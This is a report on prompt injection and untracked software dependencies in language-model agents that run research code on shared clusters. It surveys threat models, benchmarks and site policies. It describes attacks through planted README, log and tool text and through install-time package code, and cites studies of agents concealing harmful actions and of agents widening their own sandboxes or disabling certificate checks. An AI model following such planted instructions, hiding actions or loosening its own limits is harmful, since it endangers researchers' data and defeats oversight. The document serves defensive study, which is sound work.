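# Prompt injection and untracked dependencies in language-model agents that run code for research

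## How research agents run code and what they take in from outside

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell or a web search. Researchers have begun to give these agents much of the routine work of a study. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) list literature search, coding, experiments, data processing, figures and drafting as work that agents can take over, while a human remains responsible for the research question and the final judgement. Their paper is a perspective article and does not measure how common this practice is.

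A research agent has to read text and run software that strangers wrote. Reading the text creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside party as an instruction and the agent does something that nobody responsible for it asked for. Running the software can introduce an untracked dependency, which is a package, model, dataset or service that a result relies on but that no record names with its exact version and source. Even without an attacker, an untracked dependency can make a correct result impossible to reproduce a year later.

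### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it relies on a second program, the harness, to open files and run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on file and network permissions, the current folder and, last, the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a project's README file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

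Text that enters this loop tends to stay in it. Each new prompt contains the previous one in full, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A sentence from a README that the agent printed at step 3 is therefore still in the input at step 40. Codex replaces the prompt with a condensed version only when it approaches the model's length limit, and a planted sentence may or may not survive the condensing.

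Codex also runs its shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool but not to tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### A reproduction on a university cluster

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A researcher asks an agent to reproduce a published analysis on the university's cluster, a set of shared machines where users submit jobs to a queue. The agent works under the researcher's account. It takes in outside material at nearly every step as it reads the paper, clones the accompanying repository, installs the packages the code needs, loads a CSV file, submits a job, reads the log and writes a summary.

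| Step | As text | As code | As data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | Body, captions, supplement, text invisible to a human reader | | Published values to compare against |
| Clone the repository | README, comments, instruction files for agents | Analysis scripts | Bundled files |
| Install packages | Installer messages, documentation | The packages and whatever they need in turn | |
| Load the CSV file | Column names and any cells the agent prints | | The values |
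| Submit the job | Replies from the queue | Any program the scripts download | Datasets or model weights the scripts download |
| Read the log | Everything the running code printed | | Reported results |
| Write the summary | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The columns describe how material is used, and the same file can be used in more than one way. A CSV file is data to the analysis script, but it becomes text in the prompt when the agent prints ten rows to check the column names. The log is easy to mistake for the agent's own output, although code from the repository and a dozen packages produced most of its lines.

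A cloned repository contains the widest mix of material among these sources. Besides scripts and documentation, it may hold a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with the project's guidance for coding agents. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automatically review proposed code changes on GitHub, and found that the harnesses loaded such files from an outsider's unapproved contribution with the same authority as the operator's own instructions. Reproducing an analysis is a different job from code review, but cloning a stranger's repository can put the same kind of file in the agent's working folder.

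The agent takes in nothing new from outside in the last step, when it writes the summary. But the summary may be all that the researcher reads, and any error from the earlier steps appears there in fluent prose.

### How prompt injection got its name

On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term. It drew little notice until September, when Riley Goodside published a series of examples. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

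A day later, the programmer Simon Willison independently proposed the same name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by pasting a user's input into a string, and input with the right punctuation ends the intended query and starts another. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the input separately, so that the database software treats the input as a value whatever it contains. Willison hoped for something similar in language models. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-edit-001, already accepted instruction and input as separate parameters, but injections in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling the fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

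A model can obey instructions in a README because it receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text. A harness labels the pieces. In Codex, each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool output has its own type. These labels indicate how much weight the model should give a passage, but they do not isolate the passage from the rest of the input. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", from which a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions count. Training can make a model less likely to obey a README, but according to a formal argument about designs that enforce rules outside the model, training cannot fully separate commands from data.

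In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. That doesn't fit the cluster well, because only the researcher types there and has no reason to attack their own agent. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described *indirect* prompt injection, which does fit. The system retrieves the attacker's instruction while working, in material such as a web page, an email or a code file, and the attacker never accesses the victim's session.

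They demonstrated it on mock assistants built on text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they hid instructions in a comment in a page's source code, invisible to visitors, and opened the page with the chat sidebar on. The model followed the instructions and in most cases kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Bing's filter blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they were in a page. These demonstrations used systems from early 2023 and did not include success rates. Later experiments measured success rates on newer models.

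People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing output that its maker forbids. Willison observes that a jailbreak embarrasses the vendor, so developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as someone else's problem. In the running example, however, injection would harm the researcher and everyone who shares the researcher's files.

### The lethal trifecta

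Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning content an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

An ordinary reproduction task involves private data, untrusted content and network access, even without any unusual configuration. The researcher's account can read login keys, access tokens and the group's unpublished data. The paper, repository, CSV file and log are all untrusted. The agent needs network access to clone the repository and install packages. An attacker can use almost any outgoing request to steal data, since the stolen text can be included in the web address that the agent is told to open.

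Willison advises removing one of the three elements of the "lethal trifecta". In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, he argued in June 2026 that the outgoing channel is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. Restricting that channel is harder for an agent that often downloads software than for a chatbot.

The test also covers little besides data theft. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of its search results, an attack that needs neither private data nor an outgoing channel. OpenAI acknowledges the same gap in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. In help text quoted by Willison, it says an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". A research pipeline, the chain from literature and data through code to a reported result, has to produce accurate results, and an injection could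 make an agent report a wrong number even if the agent cannot leak any data.

### Packages, manifests and lockfiles

A dependency is software that other software needs to run. Python programmers mostly install dependencies with pip, a package manager that downloads packages from an index (PyPI by default), along with whatever those packages need. A dependency is transitive when only another dependency needs it. Most users never see the names of their transitive dependencies.

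A manifest lists the packages a project needs, often with a loose version requirement such as numpy 2.0 or later. Installing from the same manifest in March and in October can therefore produce different software. A lockfile fixes the exact versions, and often the file hashes, of everything installed. Several Python tools had their own lockfile formats before the language got a common one. Cannon (2024) proposed the common format in *PEP 751*, and the Python project accepted it on 31 March 2025.

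In the worked example in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification*, the user asks for two packages, cattrs and numpy, and the lockfile lists three: cattrs 24.1.2, numpy 2.2.3, and attrs 25.1.0, which cattrs needs. For each file, the lockfile gives the address, size, upload time and SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the file does. Numpy has two files with different hashes, one for Windows and one for Linux, so a methods section that reports only "numpy 2.2.3" doesn't show which one ran.

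pip's *Secure installs* describes hash checking as all or nothing. Once it is on, every package needs a hash, including transitive dependencies, because a single unhashed requirement would be enough to let in malicious code. A hash shows only that the installed file matches the recorded one, so if the file was already malicious when someone locked it, installing from the lockfile will install the same malicious file.

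A Python lockfile does not cover some dependencies at all. Setuptools' *Drawbacks of installing source distributions (sdist) and how to improve reproducibility* points out that many projects rely on compilers and system libraries that the standard metadata does not declare. People often assume these are present. On a cluster, they usually come from the site's own installation, which administrators update on their own schedule. The lockfile format also does not cover the datasets a script downloads during a job or the hosted models it queries.

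Suppose the agent in the running example hits an import error, installs the missing package manually, reruns the job and gets the published number. It truthfully reports success. But the repository's manifest still lacks the package, so the result has an untracked dependency unless the agent or the harness kept a lasting record of the install.

### Code that runs on installation

By default, installing a package can run code as well as copy files. According to pip's documentation, installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

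Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is a ready-made archive that pip unpacks. A source distribution holds the author's source files, which pip must first turn into a wheel. pip's *Build System Interface* describes how pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools that the package specifies, and calls a build program, which the package also specifies, to produce the wheel. The build tools are dependencies too, but a later listing of the installed packages does not show them because they are in a temporary folder.

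pip calls this environment isolated, which is accurate but easy to misread. It keeps the build tools' versions apart from the user's. It does not confine them: the build code runs with the user's permissions and can read the user's login keys, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. The handbook passes on a count by Christopher Ariza that 454 of the 1,000 top PyPI packages still ship a setup.py, the older kind of build script. That figure overstates the everyday exposure, because pip runs the script only when it builds from source, and many packages offer a wheel as well.

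A user can tell pip to refuse source distributions, which removes the build step, but the package's code can still run later. Importing a package runs the code in it. A wheel can also place a .pth file among the installed packages. According to the documentation of Python's *site* module, Python executes any line in that file that begins with "import" every time it starts, even if no program ever uses the package. Python will ignore those lines from version 3.18. But version 3.15 introduced .start files, which name functions to run at startup, so the Python proposal behind the change describes it as narrowing the route without closing it. Attackers used the .pth route in March 2026, in a release of the package litellm, and the import route a month later in lightning.

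An agent on a cluster can install a package and everything it depends on with one short command. A researcher who approves "pip install" with a package name is allowing an unknown amount of code, mostly by people they have never heard of, to run under their own account.

### Where the two risks meet

Injected text takes effect only if the model acts on it, and the model may ignore it. Package code runs without going through the model, so once an install has started, even perfect resistance to injection makes an agent no safer. An unrecorded package does damage even when no one is acting maliciously.

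A document that an agent reads can also name the package it installs. In August 2026 Willison described a hypothetical third-party package whose instructions say to fetch some model files with a small helper tool before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out every file it can reach. The instructions don't look like an attack, because many honest projects ask for the same thing. Willison was responding to tests that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in versions of the coding agent Claude Code public on 17 July 2026. He did not try his scenario against those models. The case is hard because an agent that follows the instructions is doing what a careful human colleague would probably do.

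A package can also contain injected instructions. Greshake and colleagues put an instruction in a code comment inside a package. When a user opened the package in an editor, GitHub Copilot included the comment in its context and changed its suggestions. Automated tests cannot catch this, since a comment does nothing when the program runs. The effect was fragile in 2023 and weakened considerably inside larger programs, where Copilot's heuristics chose which snippets the model saw. An agent in a loop has no such filter by default, so when it prints a package's source file to find out why a job failed, the comment enters its context with the rest of the file.

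## Threat models for agents on shared research computers

An agent on a cluster that follows instructions planted by an attacker can do serious harm without breaking any access rules. It runs under the researcher's account, which can often open data and use computing time belonging to several projects. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls this the problem of the "hijacked authorized agent" and examines it in high-performance computing (HPC), the field of clusters and supercomputers. The paper analyzes what an attacker could do and reports no experiments.

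### The hijacked authorized agent

Li calls an agent hijacked when input from its ordinary work diverts it from its assigned task, even though the user's account and the tool settings allow each step it takes. The attacker needs no administrator rights, stolen password or flaw in the file system.

Li assumes that the user launched the agent on purpose, for a specific task, and that its access is valid and correctly set up. Li also assumes that the cluster's control systems are trustworthy, including the scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns them to machines. The attacker has no administrator access, has not altered the model, and can only influence something the agent will read, run or receive. The assumptions are strict because an attacker who can already open files without permission is exploiting a failure of ordinary access control that has little to do with the agent.

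Li's example is an agent that has to find out why a job in project A failed, for a user who also belongs to project B. On the cluster from the running example, the attack could go like this:

1. The agent prints the job's log, because the error message is in it.
2. The log also contains a passage from an attacker that points the agent to files in project B.
3. The agent opens those files. The file system checks the researcher's membership of project B, which is valid, and returns them.
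4. The harness adds the contents to the prompt and sends it to the model provider over an encrypted connection that the site allows.
5. The agent submits an unrelated job that the passage asked for, and the scheduler charges it to the researcher's allocation.

The system's records show a researcher reading their own files and submitting a job. The agent stayed within the researcher's account permissions but did more than the debugging task implicitly authorized, and the cluster has no record of that task.

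By step 4, project B's data has gone from the cluster to the model provider, which may already breach a data agreement. An outside attacker still needs a further step to collect it, such as getting the agent to save a copy in a directory that the attacker can also read.

The example also depends on who could write to the log. A malicious package running inside the job could print the passage, but it would already have the researcher's permissions and could open project B's files itself. Planting text is more useful to an attacker who can get text into the log but can't run code as the researcher, such as someone who supplies a data file whose cells the script prints, or another user whose job writes to the same output directory. It could also help an attacker whose code runs on a machine without internet access, if the agent runs on a machine that has it.

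### Attacker classes and attack surfaces

Li divides attackers into five classes by what they can influence. The right-hand column applies them to the reproduction task.

| Class | What the attacker can do | In the reproduction task |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Write or influence a scientific file the agent will read | The repository's README or a metadata field |
| C2 | Influence output from jobs or the scheduler | Error text in the job log |
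| C3 | Control a tool's description or output | A build helper or an MCP server |
| C4 | Write to shared storage or to shared space on a machine | A cached file in a directory the group shares |
| C5 | Control another agent that works with this one | A message from an agent that prepared the data |

Li also describes five attack surfaces. The first is the shared file system, where an attacker's text can sit in a results file or cache until an agent reads it, perhaps months later.

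Scheduler output and job logs are harder to avoid, because an agent must read them to repair a failed job. Li cites a system by Mondesire and colleagues in which several agents built and repaired more than 200 HPC software packages, using compiler errors and build logs to decide each next step. An agent that reads logs can usually also run scheduler commands, so text planted in a log could make it resubmit jobs until the allocation runs out.

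Tools and software modules are an attack surface because users often trust them by local convention. A false description of a tool can steer an agent towards it before any of the tool's code runs. Agents working together can also split a data theft into steps that look ordinary. For example, one agent writes a file, another reads protected data and a third sends the data to an approved model provider.

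The remaining surface, cross-project access, concerns what a hijacked agent can reach more than how the injected text gets in. A follow-up paper, *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats it as a property of the hijacked agent. The paper also describes an injection route through temporary directories. When the scheduler places two users' jobs on the same machine, one job can leave text in /tmp for the other user's agent to find.

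### What account-level controls verify and miss

Li compares existing controls with the information an operator would need to recognise a hijacked agent. We apply that comparison to projects A and B below.

| Control | What it verifies or records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether a command came from the user's request or from the log |
| File permissions | Which files the account may open | That project B is not part of this task |
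| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much computing time the account uses | That planted text prompted the extra job |
| Isolation between users | That users' processes, files and network traffic stay separate | Redirection inside one user's own session |
| File and network auditing | Data moving through the channels it observes | Project B's data inside a normal request to the model provider |
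| The agent's action log | What the agent did | Whether an action served the task or the planted text |

These controls still reduce the damage. A quota caps the computing time an attacker can waste, and private temporary directories would block attacks through /tmp.

The action log comes closest to what an investigator needs. If the harness keeps a full transcript, the investigator can see the user's request, the planted passage and the next command in order, but cannot tell from these whether the command was part of the task. A suspicious command is weak evidence of a hijacking because agents also overstep with no attacker involved. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on Harvard's cluster turned off certificate checks, opened file permissions to everyone and widened their own sandboxes, and attributes this to eagerness to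 finish the task.

Ordinary account records may not show whether a person or an agent acted. Zheng and colleagues had to infer this by tracing each process on the login nodes, the machines where users connect, back to a known agent harness or a person's shell.

An unwanted job at least appears in the accounting records. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) points out that a forged result has the same form as a genuine one, so it can't be detected from the output. Metere's company makes such a runtime.

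### Retrieved text as a dependency

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, starts from software supply chains rather than clusters. Conventional software has a list of dependencies that someone can check before it runs, but an agent finds many of its dependencies while running. The survey counts the documents an agent retrieves and the tools it chooses among these dependencies. The attacker leaves material where agents are likely to look, without touching the model or the machines that host it.

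In their example, a travel agent searches for hotels in Berlin, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a Python library recommended in the post. The example closely resembles Willison's hypothetical helper tool.

The survey divides attacks into two supply chains. Attacks through data either last for one session or persist in the agent's memory or in a database it searches. Attacks through tools can happen at three points, which are easy to find in the reproduction task:

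- **Discovery**, when the agent decides which package will fix an import error. An attacker can influence the choice with a misleading description, or register a package name that models tend to invent.
- **Implementation**, when the installer fetches the code. The agent may have chosen the right package, but a transitive dependency can still be malicious.
- **Invocation**, when the agent runs the tool with the researcher's permissions. A genuine tool can do harm if planted text supplies its arguments.

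These chains can form a loop. If an agent writes a malicious instruction into a shared README and a colleague's agent reads it, the instruction spreads even if the software has no flaws.

Calling retrieved text a dependency is useful for reproducibility because it shows how much a lockfile leaves out. If a README led the agent to choose one package over another, the result depends on that README. But reinstalling the same package file restores the same code, while a model given the same README may follow it in one run and ignore it in the next. Saving the text would therefore help someone understand the result but would not guarantee that they could rebuild it. Signatures are also limited because a manipulated agent can misuse a genuine, verified tool, as Yang and colleagues note.

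*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026), a March 2026 review from Argonne National Laboratory, is broader but gives less detail about how an attack would unfold on a cluster. It sorts threats into four that arise while a model is in use and four that it places in training. Several apply to the running example: leaks of unpublished data, jobs that exhaust a shared cluster, poisoned literature databases, and model files that run an attacker's code when a program loads them. The review classes poisoned literature databases as a training threat, but an agent can consult one during a task, and Yang and colleagues class them as a runtime threat.

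Chaturvedi and colleagues found almost no security benchmarks built for science, and none for attacks that exhaust scientific computing resources. Their demonstrations used GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no newer models. These were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so they provide little evidence about an honest researcher whose agent reads a malicious file. An earlier perspective, *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), traced risks either to a user's malice or to unintended consequences of a legitimate task. A hijacked agent fits neither category well, because its user is honest but someone else intends the harm.

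### What computing centres tell their users

Computing centres have had to write rules for agents before attack rates were available. As of October 2026, Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC*, guidance for users of the Triton cluster at Aalto University in Finland, warned that a package README, GitHub comment or web page could hijack an agent, and that this is hard to detect. It also says there are "no officially approved ways to use AI agents on Aalto systems". Users may still run them, but the centre asks them to say which agent they use and how.

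Agents usually inherit the user's file permissions, and choosing a project folder does not necessarily keep an agent out of the home directory, where login keys are often stored. Aalto therefore recommends a sandbox or container that exposes only the necessary folders, and tells users to test what it blocks. Where possible, users should install software before starting the agent. Otherwise, they should review what the agent installed. They should never let an agent process confidential data.

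Aalto also offers rules to paste into files such as CLAUDE.md. Under these rules, the agent must not read credentials or run git commands, and must ask before installing software, submitting jobs or deleting files. Unlike a container's limits, which apply whatever the model does, these rules work only if the model follows them. Aalto warns that configuration alone does not make an agent safe.

Other centres have different rules. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, for a European supercomputer, adapts Aalto's text and forbids users to give their credentials to agents on third-party systems. LUMI and Harvard FAS Research Computing hold the user responsible for what an agent does. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans workflows in which an agent acts repeatedly until it reaches a goal, without a human approving each action. This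 would rule out the running example unless the researcher approved each action.

### How likely the attacks are

Li's argument shows that the attack is possible, because each step in the project A example uses access that clusters routinely give their users. The attack's success rate is a separate question and depends on how often someone plants text, how often an agent reads it and how often the model follows the instructions in it.

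Zheng and colleagues found that 19.5% of observed users on the Harvard cluster ran coding agents between 7 July and 1 August 2026, and that those users submitted 55.8% of jobs. Among agent users, 77.2% fetched something from outside the cluster. Cloning code or installing packages (58.1%) was more common than searching the web (15.6%), so a README or setup script is more likely than a search result to carry an injected prompt. The researchers measured exposure but did not count attacks, and one university's cluster may not be typical.

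Li plans to measure the model's part with a benchmark called TaskBound. Each scenario will pair a user's task with a written policy and an automatic, fixed-rule check of whether the agent broke the policy. The scenarios will cover scheduler commands, files belonging to particular projects, and silent changes to scientific parameters, data filters or records of where data came from. Following AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking, travel and office tasks, TaskBound will also measure whether the agent completes its work. Otherwise, an agent that refused to read any logs would get a perfect security score.

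No TaskBound results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Li and colleagues' November follow-up tests a monitoring system on four staged attacks, but those tests don't show how often a model would obey planted text in a real log. Metere released a separate HPC benchmark in October, but most of its scenarios are attacks on the system that supervises the agents.

### Setting limits on exploratory work

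Any defence that confines an agent to its assignment, including TaskBound, needs a written policy for every task. Unlike a benchmark designer, who knows what the task requires, a researcher has to write the policy before the work begins. Li leaves open how to do this when the work is exploratory.

Suppose the scripts in the running example need a reference dataset that the paper omits, and the group keeps its copy in project B. An agent would have a legitimate reason to look there. A policy that allows only project A's files would stop it, while one that allows both projects would also permit the reads in Li's attack. The legitimate read and the malicious one could even be the same command on the same file.

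Li and colleagues offer three ways to write the profile of limits for their monitor: the user states the limits, a language model infers them from the task description, or the site supplies a template. They acknowledge that the protection is only as strong as the profile, and that an action the profile does not cover does not count as a violation. In their controlled tests, the monitor detected none of the four attacks when it used a minimal profile that limited only file paths. A language model also has little information for inferring limits when the task description is a single sentence.

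The researcher could approve each action instead, as Arizona requires. But agents on the Harvard cluster issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, or more than 200 an hour, and few people would read that many requests carefully. As a compromise, the agent could start with narrow limits and ask only when it needs to exceed them. Planted text can influence those requests too. If an attacker writes in the log that the reference data has moved to project B, the agent has a plausible reason to ask for access, and a researcher who knows that project B holds such data would probably agree.

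Limits on files and commands also do little to protect the analysis. An agent that changes a filter threshold inside project A stays within those limits, and trying different thresholds may be what the researcher asked for. TaskBound can check for such changes because its designer decides in advance which ones the task allows. Exploratory work may have no agreed threshold to check against.

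## Experiments with instructions hidden in documents, logs and tool output

Since 2024, researchers have planted instructions in documents, logs and tool output to measure how often models follow them. The attacks' success rates range from zero to nearly 100%. The rate depends partly on the model, but also on the agent's own instructions, the attacker's persistence and the form of the planted text.

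### How an injection experiment works

The experimenter gives an agent a legitimate task, such as finding out why a job failed, and plants an instruction in material the agent will read during the task. The instruction is to do something the user would not want, such as giving everyone access to a private folder. When the run ends, a success test checks whether the agent carried out the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it did.

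The experimenter also counts completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing can appear secure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a mild case of this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attack succeeded under the default prompt, but in the transcripts the model often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers switched to a prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act.

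A strict success test can also make an agent look safer than it is. If the agent tries to follow a planted instruction to transfer money but sends it to the wrong account, the test counts the attack as a failure.

### AgentDojo and its successors

Counting successful attacks and completed tasks together goes back to AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo has more than 900 pairings of an ordinary task with an attacker's goal across its simulated applications. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Fixed rules then check the state of the simulated application, such as whether an email was sent, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement. The benchmark also gives the agent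 each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can do it.

We can no longer learn much about strong models from AgentDojo's original attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of these attacks against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 0.2% succeeded.

Newer benchmarks make it harder for an agent to tell the attack from the task. AgentDyn, from 2026, has 60 tasks in GitHub, shopping and daily-life settings, which yield 560 attack cases. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it adds longer workflows, plans that change along the way and helpful instructions from third parties. An agent therefore can't pass by ignoring everything outsiders write, just as an agent that needs a README to learn how to build code can't ignore the README. *AutoDojo* (2026), a generative benchmark, sorted AgentDyn's tasks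 by how much the user had specified and found that only 18 of the 60 were fully specified. The others left the action or its details open, so an agent may have to work these out from what it reads.

AgentDyn's test of CaMeL, a design that enforces rules outside the model, shows why both counts matter. No attack succeeded with any model tested, but the agents also completed none of their tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each setting.

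### The 2026 public competition

Fixed attacks go out of date as models and defences change, so some researchers pay people to invent new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI developers and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

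Each scenario opened with a prepared conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. Participants wrote the text for one marked spot in material the agent was reading, such as an email, a source file or a web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had business, household or developer tools. In 15 it worked in a software repository, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface. The organisers built the repository scenarios from real open-source projects and transcripts of real coding tools. Participants could place their text in a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. In one scenario, they had to use text in a build file to make the agent run a destructive command and present it to the user as routine maintenance.

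In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed it. A program checked for the action, and a language model scored the reply. The concealment requirement suits the reproduction task, where the researcher may read only the agent's summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (the results leave out four pilot scenarios). General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Kimi K2 scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of hard science questions, but its attack success rate was 4.8%.

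Coding agents had the lowest rate, at 2.51%, compared with 3.13% for graphical interfaces and 4.82% for other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is because the coding scenarios, which used real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. If so, coding agents may not be safer, and one working on an unfamiliar cluster could have a rate above 2.51%.

The concealment requirement also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those cases met the requirement, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions met it. The rate of harmful actions is the better guide to damage on a cluster, because a deleted folder is lost even if the summary mentions it.

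The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks transferred much better from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way round. The 44 rerun attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. One participant submitted 63 versions of a template that told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

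Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance, including which tools the agent had already used, and knew the exact action to aim for. Someone who plants text in a public repository usually doesn't know who will clone it or what task their agent will have. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off separate filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. On Kimi K2, the one model tested with and without it, reasoning reduced the success rate of reused attacks from 35% to 30%.

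The term "upper bound" fits the attackers' knowledge better than their skill. The success rate counts every failed draft as an attempt, so a practised attacker with a tested text could succeed more often. The contest also did not let attackers continue over several turns.

### Instructions in logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests what debugging agents do when the logs they read contain an attack. The benchmark has 42 entries from five kinds of cloud log: application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity and logs from small hosted functions. Thirty-two contain an attack and ten are harmless controls. An attacker often needs no special access to plant text in such a log, because many applications record the input that caused an error.

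Shah ran eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026, with five runs per entry. The agents could request any shell command, but the harness intercepted and classified the commands without running them. An "active" prompt told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems. A "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word (active) | Issued any dangerous command (active) | Ran the planted command (passive) | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs (active) |
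|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Some harmless logs describe an incident that someone has already fixed, and a model may run the old fix again. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (last column) as on logs with attacks. Much of its 15.6% may therefore have little to do with the attacker. Sonnet 4.6 issued none on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced it even though it never ran the planted command.

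Attacks that resembled ordinary operations text could succeed where blatant ones failed. GPT-4o resisted an entry marked as a system override in all five runs, but ran the planted command in all five when a log attributed it to a numbered company procedure. Detecting an attack didn't always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received the data, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

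Among commercial filters, Google's Model Armor flagged none of the 32 attacks and Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one, though both flagged the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log format.

A research agent told to fix a failed job is in much the same position as Shah's active agents. One of the attacks resembles a common cluster problem. An error report about a missing shared library includes a recommendation to download and unpack an archive, and a real fix might look the same.

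The passive results suggest that the agent should diagnose the failure and a researcher should approve the repair. But Shah counted only the commands that agents issued. A passive agent could still have recommended the planted fix in its report, and a researcher who trusted the report might run it. Like Aalto's rules for CLAUDE.md, the passive prompt works only if the model follows it, and Llama did not in 30% of runs. Shah recommends giving a debugging agent only the tools it needs, such as tools that can only read logs.

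The percentages may not apply to a cluster, where fewer outsiders can get text into a log. Shah also wrote all the attacks, classified commands with simple text patterns and tested no production agent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the tests predate the Claude 5 models.

### Planted data that poses as trusted data

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described *agent data injection*, in which an attacker plants text that poses as data the agent has reason to trust, so the attacker doesn't have to write a command.

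In one example, a tool returns emails as structured records. The mail service fills in the sender's address, so the agent can rely on it, but an attacker can write a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with a different sender. Ordinary software reads all of it as body text, but a language model may see two emails, one of them from a trusted colleague.

Choi and colleagues define the difference from ordinary injection by where the model misplaces the text. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's addition to *U*:

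- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
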